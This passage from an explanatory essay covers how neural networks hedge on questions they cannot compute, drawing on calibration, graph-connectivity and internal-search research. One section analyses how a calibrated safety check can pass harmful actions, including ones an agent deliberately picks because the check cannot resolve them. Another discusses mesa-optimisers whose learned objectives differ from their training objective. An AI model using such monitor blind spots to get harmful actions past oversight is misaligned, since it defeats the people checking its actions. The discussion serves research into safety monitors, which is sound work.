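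A third experiment, from *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), examined the internal components that models use for arithmetic written in digits. When a model did not use these components on the same arithmetic written in words, it almost always failed, but it could still fail when it did use them. NeuroSAT, by contrast, can confirm success but not failure.

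A probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it to compute its output. Good average calibration may also require only that a model can predict how its own answers would be distributed, which is easier than predicting whether they would be correct. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict this distribution from the question alone. The models for which the add-ons worked best were also the best calibrated.

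### How a network flattens its output

In its last step, a language model scores each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become about 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores to 2, 1 and 0 keeps the ranking the same but spreads the probabilities more evenly, to about 67%, 24% and 9%.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies individual neurons that do almost exactly this. Just before computing the scores, the model rescales its internal list of numbers to a standard size. An "entropy neuron" adds a large component to this list that has almost no direct effect on any score. The rescaling then shrinks everything else. If the component doubles the overall size, the rescaling halves the scores.

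In GPT-2 Small, one such neuron slightly raised the loss when the model's top token was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens. The model became confident during the repeat because it could copy. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. The neuron became much less active when they disabled three components that detect repetition. It therefore adjusts confidence, but other parts of the network have to compute when to do so.

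They also found neurons that move the output toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Those frequencies are the best prediction a model can make if it has extracted nothing from the context.

A network can also fall back on such averages without neurons that specialise in it. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training data. Across eight datasets, the outputs moved toward a constant close to the best output for a network that ignores its input. With log loss, that best output is the overall frequency of each answer. Their explanation is that an unfamiliar input partly misses the patterns that the weights pick up, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the result depends mostly on the biases, which are fixed numbers that each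 layer adds whatever the input. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead a network.

This only helps if hard instances look unfamiliar. A list of a hundred rotations looks familiar if training included many lists of that length, and the formulas NeuroSAT failed to solve looked much like those it solved. The constant can also be the wrong hedge. The greatest common divisor of two random numbers is 1 about 61% of the time overall, but 84% of the time among the pairs Charton's networks could not tell apart.

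*Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that networks with unbounded outputs and no rescaling may produce ever more extreme values instead of a constant. The paper describes the constant as more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value.

Language models can learn how to hedge on questions they cannot answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, finetuned Llama 2 7B models on multiple-choice questions. For the first model, the correct answers to questions outside its knowledge were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model's output approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C. Both models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

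A similar experiment with trivia shows that a model can hedge on the right questions only if it can recognise them. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question learned to give that reply to unfamiliar questions. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, the model gave the reply about equally often whether or not it could have answered. These models lacked facts rather than layers, but a network that runs out of layers also needs some way to recognise the questions it cannot answer.

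### Confidence after pretraining

Later training often weakens the link between confidence and accuracy, as the comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B showed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of this effect to the chat format. Models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user, so the difficulty of the question cannot explain the difference. According to evidence cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the confidence that models state in words is better calibrated than the probabilities of instruction-tuned models, but still tends to be too high.

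After later training, a model's internal numbers still contain some information about how likely its answers are to be correct. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to recover calibrated confidence from those numbers.

A simpler repair is to replace each confidence level with the model's accuracy at that level, measured on questions with known answers. *BAS* (2026) did this for five models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and their calibration error fell from between 60% and 90% to a few per cent. But if a model reports 95% confidence every time and is right 10% of the time, the repaired model reports 10% every time, which still doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The repair also depends on how closely the known questions match those that users later ask.

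It is harder to train a model to state its confidence before it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) describes how the training signal for these early estimates can be too weak relative to the rewards for correct answers and for confidence stated after reasoning. The estimates then collapse to a few values and never recover, leaving the model with little more than a few average success rates.

### What a calibrated safety check can miss

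Suppose a safety check estimates the probability that a proposed action is harmful and blocks any action above 1%. It solves some cases and gives them probabilities near 0 or 1. Of the cases it cannot solve, 0.5% are harmful. If nothing it computes separates the harmful ones from the rest, it minimizes log loss by giving every unsolved case a probability of 0.5%. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they all fall below the threshold, so in 100,000 such cases the check would allow all 500 harmful actions.

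By the check's own standard, this is not a mistake. A threshold of 1% makes sense if a harmful action is about 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, and in that case accepting a 0.5% risk is better than blocking. Working out the case would be worth up to half as much as avoiding one wrongly blocked action. But the user cannot see from the number that more computation would remove the risk. A drug that harms one patient in 200, for reasons nobody can predict from the available data, would also get 0.5%, and more computation would not help there.

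Calibration also applies only to the mix of cases in training. If a person or an AI agent deliberately proposes actions that the check cannot work out, far more than 0.5% of them may be harmful, but the check will still give each one a 0.5% chance of being harmful.

NeuroSAT suggests that a check for harm might often be in this position. Once a network has found a specific way for an action to cause harm, it may be able to verify it, much like a satisfying assignment, but confirming that no such way exists is usually much harder. NeuroSAT's failed searches are easy to notice because half of its formulas were satisfiable, so a formula still has a 22% chance of being satisfiable after the search fails. If only 0.5% of the formulas had been satisfiable, that chance would have been 0.14%, which looks like a confident "no". Bengio's suggestion of reading outputs as "true", "false" or "unknown"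 would not catch this, because a 0.14% or 0.5% probability of harm reads as "false".

A cautious check using the confidence intervals from the Scientist AI proposal would compare the top of the interval with the threshold. Whether this helps depends on what the interval measures.

An interval for the average rate of harm would not help. If 500 of 100,000 unresolved training cases were harmful, the 95% interval would run from about 0.46% to 0.54%, well below the threshold. Comparing several networks of the same depth might not help either. If none of them can solve these cases, they should all estimate a risk of about 0.5%, and their agreement would make the estimate look reliable.

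Even an interval for the individual case can fail. If the available information settles whether each action is harmful, the correct probability is always 0 or 1. Suppose the method guarantees that the interval contains the correct probability in 99% of cases. An interval from 0 to 0.6% meets that guarantee here because the correct probability is 0 in 99.5% of cases, but it misses every harmful case.

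The interval would have to cover every value the estimate could reach if the system kept computing on that case. For an unresolved case, it would run from 0 to 1. The check would then either block every unresolved action, including 199 harmless ones for each harmful one, or send them to a slower system that can resolve them.

To produce such an interval, the network has to recognise that the case is unresolved. LawZero's 2026 design approaches this by asking the Predictor about the correct probability itself. Suppose the question is whether the correct probability of harm is above 1%. For the drug, the answer is no, and a good predictor would give "yes" a probability near 0. For an unresolved action, it would give "yes" a probability of 0.5%, because the correct probability of harm is 100% for one such action in 200. The two answers differ by only half a percentage point, so the check would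 need a much stricter threshold for this question and very accurate probabilities near zero. If the network cannot distinguish resolved cases from unresolved ones, the difference disappears. For example, if one action in ten is unresolved and the other nine are harmless, its best estimate for every action is 0.05%.

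## What do questions beyond a network's reach do to its training?

Training adjusts one set of weights to lower the average loss over all questions, including those the network has too few layers to solve. The hard questions can therefore change how it answers the easy ones. Ye, Fu and colleagues studied this effect in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* (2025), using a task for which they could calculate exactly which questions were out of reach. They presented a later version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*.

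### Finding routes by multiplying a matrix

The network receives a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and must determine whether a route joins each pair of nodes. The distance between two connected nodes is the number of links on the shortest route between them. The graph's diameter is the largest such distance, ignoring pairs that no route joins.

An adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for each node. It has a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 where they are not. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 where a node's row meets its own column. Multiplying this matrix by itself k − 1 times gives its kth power, whose entries count the ways of getting from one node to another in k moves, where staying put is also a move. An entry is therefore above zero exactly when the two nodes are at most k links apart. For four nodes in a line, P–Q–R–S, the row for P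 looks like this:

| Power of the matrix | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

S is three links from P, so its entry first rises above zero in the third power.

The theory covers a simplified "disentangled" transformer, in which each layer stores its result beside the earlier ones instead of adding it to them. Attention multiplies three copies of the network's current numbers together. Two copies determine which nodes each node takes information from, and the third contains that information. One layer can therefore cube the matrix, a second can reach its ninth power, and a third its 27th. With L layers, the network can answer correctly for every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L.

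Ye and colleagues also prove that a network with L layers gets at least one graph beyond the 3^L limit wrong, provided that no weight is negative and the graph has enough nodes. If some layer gives an unconnected pair a positive score, they can build a graph that contains the same error and a chain longer than 3^L. Otherwise, information spreads at most three times as far with each layer, so the network misses connected pairs more than 3^L steps apart.

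Trained networks reached this limit. On random graphs, simplified transformers with two layers were right more than 99% of the time about pairs up to 9 links apart, and those with three layers did as well up to 27 links. Beyond those distances they were unreliable. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 links. These results support the claim that the limit grows with depth.

### Two chains of ten

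Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair had an 8% chance of a link. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind but did far worse on unusual ones. They almost never got the whole graph right when it was made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although its diameter is 9 and two layers are enough for that. They also failed on two separate groups of ten in which every node was linked to every other node in its group.

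A graph counted as right only if every pair was right. A network that got 99% of the 190 pairs right, with its errors scattered at random, would get only about 15% of graphs entirely right, so the near-zero scores on chains don't show that most pairs were wrong. But the networks passed the same test on random graphs, so something about the chains caused the failures. Memorisation doesn't explain them, because training used a billion graphs and showed each one only once. Adding layers and changing the training settings did not help.

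### Why distant pairs strengthen a shortcut

The weights of the simplified transformer split into two parts, which Ye and colleagues call channels. The algorithmic channel passes information only along links and computes the powers of the matrix. The heuristic channel adds up information from the whole graph, regardless of which nodes are linked. It mainly produces a score based on the two nodes' degrees (the number of links each has).

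In random graphs, nodes' degrees are a useful clue to whether two nodes are connected. With 20 nodes and an 8% chance of each link, a node has 1.5 links on average, and about a fifth of the nodes have none, so no route can reach them. Nodes with several links usually belong to the same large cluster. Degrees don't help when the graph is two separate, fully linked groups of ten, because every node has nine links but more than half of the pairs have no route between them.

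The theory uses log loss on each pair, so it treats a score of z as a probability p = 1 − e^(−αz) that the pair is connected, where α is a positive constant. If the pair is unconnected, the loss is αz, and training pushes the score down with a constant force of α. If the pair is connected, training pushes the score up with a force of α(1 − p)/p, which is about 0.01α when p is 0.99, α when p is 0.5, and 99α when p is 0.01.

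A two-layer network that uses only the algorithmic channel finds no route between a connected pair ten links apart. Its score is therefore zero, and the probability it gives to a connection is a tiny minimum that the theory sets to keep the loss finite. This confident wrong answer produces a very large upward force on the score. But nothing in the algorithmic channel travels more than nine links, so no small change to that channel can raise the score, and the force acts only on the heuristic channel.

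The algorithmic channel can raise the probabilities of connected pairs within reach close to 1, after which these pairs have little further effect on either channel. Unconnected pairs keep weakening the heuristic channel wherever it gives them a positive score. If nearly all connected pairs are within reach, the heuristic channel therefore shrinks towards zero.

In one-layer networks, the measured weights roughly followed this course. Both channels grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, because either one helps with easy connected pairs. The algorithmic channel's share then kept rising while the heuristic channel's share fell.

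The theorems explain only part of this. The theorem on the heuristic's disappearance assumes that the downward forces outweigh the upward ones, without deriving this from the share of hard graphs. The theorem on the heuristic's growth covers graphs in which a path joins every pair of nodes. Such graphs are rare in the 20-node experiment, where about four nodes per graph have no links. The same upward force acts on any connected pair that is too far apart for the network's reach, but the theorem doesn't establish how the forces balance in a graph with several separate parts.

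### Is the shortcut a hedge?

Suppose the heuristic channel gives the same score to a large group of pairs for which the algorithm has found no route, and a fraction c of them are connected. The upward and downward forces balance when c(1 − p)/p = 1 − c, so p = c. The degree rule then gives each pair a probability equal to the connected fraction of its group, which is the hedge that minimizes log loss.

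The two channels can combine into something like the mixed strategy of claim 1, because adding their scores multiplies the probabilities they each give to "unconnected". The heuristic makes almost no difference if the algorithm has found a route and puts that probability near zero, but it alone determines the answer if the algorithm has found nothing.

This sum can't remove the hedge after the algorithm has ruled out a route. If the ninth step from a node reaches no new nodes, the network has explored that whole part of the graph, and every node outside it must be unconnected. A network could use this check to answer "unconnected" with confidence, but without negative weights, nothing it computes can lower a score that the heuristic has raised. Ordinary transformers have negative weights, so they could learn the check.

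However, an ideal hedge would not produce the failure on two chains. In these random graphs, fewer than one in 200 pairs of nodes with no route of nine links or fewer have a longer one, by a rough count of possible routes. The best hedge therefore gives such a pair a probability of less than 0.5% of being connected. This rounds to "no", which is the right answer for every pair of nodes in different chains. A network that combined both sources of information well would have solved the chains.

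The trained networks had evidently learned a cruder method. Random graphs almost never consist of two long chains, so training did not correct the mistake. Claim 1 therefore holds on graphs like those in training, where the networks answer correctly within their reach, but fails on equally easy graphs that look different. Ye and colleagues report only accuracy for their experiments, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers were confident.

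### Training without the hard graphs

If distant pairs cause the problem, removing them from the training data should solve it. Ye and colleagues trained the same two-layer transformer only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9. It succeeded on the two chains and did better on the two fully linked groups. The original network had enough layers for both, but because of the graphs it had trained on, it learned to solve less than its depth allowed.

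In one-layer networks, which have a capacity of 3, the same restriction raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights, measured by the sum of squared weights, to nearly 100%. Networks trained on graphs with a diameter of at most 2 handled chains of length 2 but failed at length 3, although one layer is enough for both. Networks trained on graphs with diameters of up to 4 struggled at both lengths. Training worked best when the largest diameter in the data matched the network's capacity.

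Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of hard graphs in training and found that a few did no harm. The network remained perfectly accurate on the two chains as long as the algorithmic channel held at least about 90% of the weights.

These results bear on the claim that harder questions drive networks to compute more. A question just within a network's reach can train it to use all its layers, but one beyond its reach provides no training signal to the part that would need to improve. Harder questions did help in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), which trained networks to follow chains of variable assignments, where each line refers to an earlier one. After training on chains of up to eight lines, networks with four to eight layers looked back two or three lines at a time. After training on chains of up to sixteen, networks with eight layers looked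 back four to seven. Harder data led networks of the same depth to learn a faster method, but only six of the ten networks learned the longer chains.

Restricting the data requires knowing what a network can do. This is easy for graphs but very hard for ordinary text, because nobody can sort the sentences in a training set by how many layers a network needs to process them.

### Easy questions come first

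Networks usually learn easy questions before hard ones, even when training presents them in random order. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained a language model to predict the final value of a variable in short computer programs. The model first learned programs where that value depended on a short chain of earlier assignments, then programs with longer chains. The number of lines mattered much less. On programs of 20 operations, more than any in training, accuracy still depended on chain length and was about the same as on shorter programs.

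The same pattern appears in ordinary language. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict each token nearly as well as it does with the full context. Models learned the tokens that need little context earlier in training, and those that need more than 256 tokens of context last.

This order could keep hard questions from interfering with the learning of easy ones, since a network may have solved the easy ones before the hard ones have much influence. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained one-layer and two-layer networks on text from the same artificial grammars. At one setting of the grammar, the two networks' losses fell together at first. The two-layer network then reached the lowest possible loss, while the one-layer network levelled off above it. The structure that one layer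 could not capture did not slow the one-layer network's early learning. In sparser grammars, the second layer made almost no difference.

But the easiest thing to learn first may be a shortcut, and later learning can depend on it. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to add numbers and found that they learned the most accessible correlations first, in an order unlike the one people use. When the thousands digit of each answer was replaced with a random digit from 0 to 3, only that digit became impossible to predict, but the networks also failed to learn the lower digits or learned them very late. Even after hundreds of thousands of training steps, their predictions for most lower digits were close to random guesses. The networks normally used the higher digits to help them learn the lower ones, and they could no longer do so.

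A random digit is an extreme case, because no network could predict it. But the experiment shows that an unsolvable part of a question can keep a network from learning a part it could otherwise solve.

### Training on hard questions alone

When a network has no easy questions to start with, it may learn nothing. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a task built from permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. Each question gives k permutations and the position of one item. The network has to track where the item ends up when these permutations alternate with k hidden ones, which it must learn from the training data.

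A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution, so five layers are enough for k = 16. Finding the solution is much harder, because a network that has learned only some of the hidden permutations typically predicts the answer no better than chance, so partial progress barely reduces the loss. Wang and colleagues consider methods that learn from averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does. If every question has full length, such a method needs exponentially many examples or exponentially many steps in k.

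When training also includes shorter questions, so that the lengths run 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, gradient descent can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially. In the proof, this works whether training introduces the lengths one after another or mixes them from the start.

The order can matter more in practice. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in a single pass. With 20 kinds of relation between people, about 20,000 questions were enough for chains of two relations. Chains of three took ten times as many, and chains of four a hundred times as many.

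Most of this need for data came from the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 400 for chains of two and 160,000 for chains of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the models learned chains of four from the original 20,000 questions. Starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them also greatly reduced the data needed, but simply mixing short and long chains helped only a little.

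Merrill and Sabharwal ran into the same difficulty with A5 rotations. Their transformers could not learn long lists directly and had to start with lists of two, then four, and keep doubling the length. The researchers' explanation is that until the network gets the early positions right, the later ones add a lot of noise to the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights.

Late in training, much of the signal may be noise from questions that the network will never solve. When a network spreads its probability evenly over 60 rotations, a single example pushes the correct rotation's score up with a force of 1 − 1/60, or about 0.98, and pushes each of the others down with a force of 1/60. When the network has solved a list and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the upward force is only 0.01. The pushes from unsolved lists cancel on average if the hedge is right, but they don't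 cancel exactly in any one batch, so some noise remains.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar problem, even when the model can write out its reasoning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows that if every training example needs a number of steps proportional to the size of the problem, training leaves the model practically unchanged for an exponentially long time. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), which used mathematics problems of five difficulty levels, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher on level 4 when its training left out levels 4 and 5 than when it included them. A control model trained on an equally small random sample of all levels ruled out dataset size as the cause.

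Hard examples can also help training. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) trained translation models to use prescribed technical terms. Models trained only on easy examples used the right term 78.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for those trained on the same number of hard examples. Making a quarter of the examples hard achieved most of the gain. These examples were hard for the model but presumably within its reach, like the graphs at the limit of a network's capacity.

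### Keeping two methods in one network

Larger networks might avoid the competition by learning both an exact method and a shortcut. Finzi and colleagues' transformers did something similar with Markov chains.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a transformer that traces variables through a program. The model relied on a shortcut tied to particular lines of the program, and it also developed a general mechanism that follows references from one variable to the next. This mechanism could follow one reference before it could follow two. The model kept using the shortcut throughout training.

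Networks that sort lists can also divide the work between layers. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), the random starting point determined whether a network learned a one-stage or a two-stage method. In the two-stage networks, each layer specialised in gaps of a certain size between the items. Experiments that interfered with each route separately showed that the first layer influenced the output both directly and through information it passed to the second.

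Claim 1 requires the network to use the exact method wherever it works and the shortcut only elsewhere. The sorting and variable-tracing networks show that two methods can coexist in one network, but not that the network uses the exact method whenever it works. Ye and colleagues' deeper networks also failed on the two chains, so size alone didn't fix the problem.

### How often a question comes up

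Average loss weights each type of question by how often it appears. Suppose a network has room to learn one more method. It could learn to fully solve a type of question that has 60 equally likely answers and makes up 1% of the training data, which would lower the average loss by 0.01 × ln 60 = 0.04 nats. Or it could learn to rule out half the answers to a type of question that makes up 20% of the data, which would lower it by 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14 nats. The second method lowers the log loss more, even though it doesn't fully solve the questions it applies to.

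Whether a network solves a question or hedges therefore depends on how common the question is in training as well as how hard it is, so the network may solve one of two equally hard questions and hedge on the other. Anil and colleagues cite a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that language models do better at calculations involving numbers that appear more often in their training data. Charton's networks also found many more common divisors when the training data included more small numbers.

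In amortised inference, developers still have to choose which queries to generate, however many synthetic examples a world model can supply. If questions about harmful actions are rare among them, a network of limited size will do better to use its layers for other things and answer those questions with a rough estimate based on easily computed features. Generating more examples from the same mix would not change this, but making questions about harmful actions more common would.

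## Does answering harder questions favour search inside the network?

Suppose a question lists fourteen weights and gives the total weight of those on a scale, and the network has to name the ones on the scale. Each weight is either on or off, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 possible sets. Assume all of them are equally likely and no two have the same total. Finding the right set is much harder than checking a proposed one, which only takes adding up its weights and comparing the result with the given total.

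If a network works out nothing about such a question, its best output spreads the probability evenly over all 16,384 sets, which gives a loss of 9.70 nats. The argument for claim 3 starts from losses like this one. Solved questions add almost nothing to the average loss, so nearly all the remaining improvement must come from the questions the network hedges. Rules for special cases, such as excluding any weight heavier than the total, can provide some of it. But such rules eventually stop helping, whereas a procedure that proposes sets and checks them works for any list of weights. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so it should favour that procedure.

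### Where the remaining loss comes from

Hedged questions account for most of a trained network's loss, but more computation wouldn't always help with them. Finzi and colleagues use a published formula that predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters (adjustable weights) and the amount of text it trains on. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.92 nats per token. Of this, 0.09 comes from the model's limited size and 0.14 from the limited text. The other 1.69 would remain however large both became. Much of it must come from words that the earlier text doesn't determine. Some may come from words that a much longer computation could predict, but the formula doesn't separate the two.

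More computation would help a model predict some words in detective stories, an example Finzi and colleagues quote from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the murderer's name when the story reveals it, the model has to work back from the clues, although the author may simply have chosen the murderer first and written the clues to fit.

Search also needs a way for a shallow network to check candidates, and the rotation task doesn't have one. If a shallow network could check whether a proposed rotation was the product of a long list, it could check all 60 rotations at once and so find the product. Constant-depth circuits can't find the product for lists of every length unless TC0 and NC1 are the same. Claim 3 can therefore apply only to tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

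### Mesa-optimisation

An earlier form of the argument appears in AI safety research. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Training is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimiser.

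Their main worry is that a mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Claim 3 is only about the search. In the weights example, the objective could simply be that the total matches.

Hubinger and colleagues contrast tic-tac-toe with Go, chess and shogi. A few simple rules give perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network has no use for search. The other games have far too many positions for a separate rule to cover each one, but the single strategy of looking ahead through possible moves and replies works in all of them. The best programs of the time did this with a hand-written tree search guided by a neural network. They suggest that if a network learned to play chess well without a hand-written search, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

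A toy model in the paper makes the argument more precise. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose training can do P bits of optimisation in total, and there are M different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of optimisation for itself uses up f(x) of the total. Training has to divide the rest among all M instances, but the network can apply its own x bits to whichever instance it faces. Each instance therefore gets

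(P − f(x))/M + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and each bit of search ability uses 1,000 of it. With 100 instances, training can give each instance 100 bits by putting everything into special-case rules, but only 10 by putting everything into search. With 10,000 instances, special-case rules give each instance only 1 bit, while search still gives 10. Search therefore does better relative to special-case rules as the instances become more varied.

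Hubinger and colleagues call the model's assumptions questionable, and real instances rarely require completely separate policies. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), their online version of this argument, one reader pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. Another objected that how hard it is to build an optimiser depends on the environment, because an efficient search must have knowledge of the problem built in.

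The paper also notes that x has an upper limit, because a network can only do so much computation. This limit may be low in a single forward pass. For example, a network that picks the best of a set of random candidates has to compare 1,024 of them to gain 10 bits.

The paper concentrates on reinforcement learning, but it also suggests why networks trained to predict might learn to search. People often search for good plans, so predicting what they do may require a similar process. A network that can reason about someone else's search may also be able to use the same machinery for its own searches.

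### Do rules for special cases run out?

A later chess study by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, provides a test. They trained transformers to predict how Stockfish 16, a chess program that uses search, rates each possible move. The data contained 15.3 billion move ratings from 10 million games, and the largest network had 16 layers and 270 million parameters. For each move, the network spreads its probability over 128 ranges of winning chances, so it can hedge. To play, a simple program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest average predicted chance of winning.

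With no other search, this system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

The network was still weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, with a rating of 2299 against 2711 in a tournament between programs. Two other programs, Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, were rated 440 and 478 points lower when they relied on their networks' evaluations instead of tree search. Growing the transformer from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling its size from there added only 40.

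These ratings could mean that special-case rules go much further in chess than Hubinger and colleagues expected, or that the network learned to look ahead internally. A commenter on their post had predicted the first, arguing that a large enough set of rules could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks.

Another commenter offered a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string of text, and after each turn a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version that looks random. The first player wins if the string's first bit is 1 after ten turns. No rule of thumb seems to help, so a player has to try sequences of moves.

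There are only 1,024 sequences, but SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 successive rounds, and following a single sequence to the end takes 640 rounds. A network with a few dozen layers could not do this in one pass without some unknown shortcut. Rules clearly fail in this game, and so does search within a forward pass. Such search helps only when rules fail and checking a candidate still takes few steps.

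### Search has to compete for computation

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from compression. A list of every turn through a long maze is longer than a general program for finding paths. If training tends to produce short descriptions, it might produce the path-finding program even when the network is trained on only one maze.

Ivan Vendrov rejects this argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), because short programs can be extremely slow. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is about as short as a sorting program can be, but sorting ten items takes 3.6 million shuffles on average.

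Training adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is fixed in advance, rather than looking for the shortest program. In Vendrov's illustration, the network has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Whatever the network uses to test candidates is unavailable for a better direct method. Vendrov therefore thinks training may well produce a "diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead of a search.

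The 2019 paper had already made part of this case, predicting that a penalty on running time would favour rules worked out during training. It also conjectures that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. Vendrov allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes.

A fixed budget limits the size of a search but doesn't rule it out. Checking all 16,384 subsets of fourteen weights takes at most about 230,000 additions, far fewer than the 100 million that Vendrov's example allows per step. Memory is tighter, with about six bytes available per subset. A real network would use its arithmetic much less efficiently, so these figures are a best case.

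### What a partial search is worth

Suppose one of N equally likely candidates is right, and the network can check a fraction f of them. With probability f it finds the right one, and its loss is zero. Otherwise it has ruled out the ones it checked, and its best output spreads the probability evenly over the other N(1 − f). The average loss is therefore

(1 − f) × ln(N(1 − f)).

With fourteen weights, the loss is 9.70 nats with no search, 9.04 after checking one sixteenth of the sets and 4.51 after checking half. The table gives the loss for other numbers of weights.

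| Weights | Possible sets | No search | 1,024 checks | 2,048 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 7.62 | 3.47 | 0 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 8.32 | 6.02 | 3.81 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 9.70 | 9.04 | 8.37 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 13.86 | 13.85 | 13.83 |

Each extra weight doubles the number of sets, so a network has to do twice as many checks to handle one more weight. Doing 1,024 checks helps a lot on questions just past the boundary and hardly at all on questions far beyond it. Very hard questions may contribute the most loss, but training on them does little to develop a search and can strengthen crude rules instead, as it did in the graph experiments.

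Rules can also save more nats than checks for the same amount of computation. If at least one weight is odd, exactly half of the possible sets have an odd total, so knowing whether the total is odd or even rules out half the sets. This saves 0.69 nats on every question, slightly more than 1,024 checks save when there are fourteen weights.

However, rules and checks save much more together than separately. Suppose some rules settle four of the fourteen weights, which leaves 1,024 sets. The rules alone save 2.77 nats, and 1,024 checks alone save 0.67. With both, the network always finds the answer and saves all 9.70. A network that has learned good rules therefore has the most to gain from a small search. One commenter on Vendrov's post expected networks to develop this way, by learning what usually works and using it to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree,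 but would not call a process very search-like if most of the work went into choosing where to start.

Training also has to develop the search through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search may need much of its machinery in place before it lowers the loss at all. With 16,384 candidates, the ability to check one lowers the loss by only 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.23 nats when there are 16 candidates. Training on easier questions of the same type could therefore build the machinery, and training on harder ones could then expand it.

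### Searching without trying everything

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), John Wentworth replied that Vendrov's picture of search was too narrow. People rarely generate complete plans and test them one by one. Someone planning a trip to the grocery shop may start with the tightest constraint, such as a free hour in the calendar, and ignore everything else until that is settled. They then choose a shop near where they will be.

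A search can ignore some of a problem's constraints and use the solution to this easier problem to help solve the full one. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which way to try first. Wentworth argues that such methods produce rules of thumb for many different goals, so a network doesn't have to learn new ones for each goal. A search can also break a problem into smaller problems of the same kind and solve each one the same way.

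In the weights example, splitting the fourteen weights into two groups of seven leaves only 128 possible sets in each group. A network can then compute 256 totals instead of 16,384 and look for a pair, one from each group, that adds up to the weight on the scale. With 1,024 totals, it can handle eighteen weights this way, compared with ten if it tries every set. The method needs few sequential steps, because the network can compute all the totals at once and attention is good at looking up a matching number.

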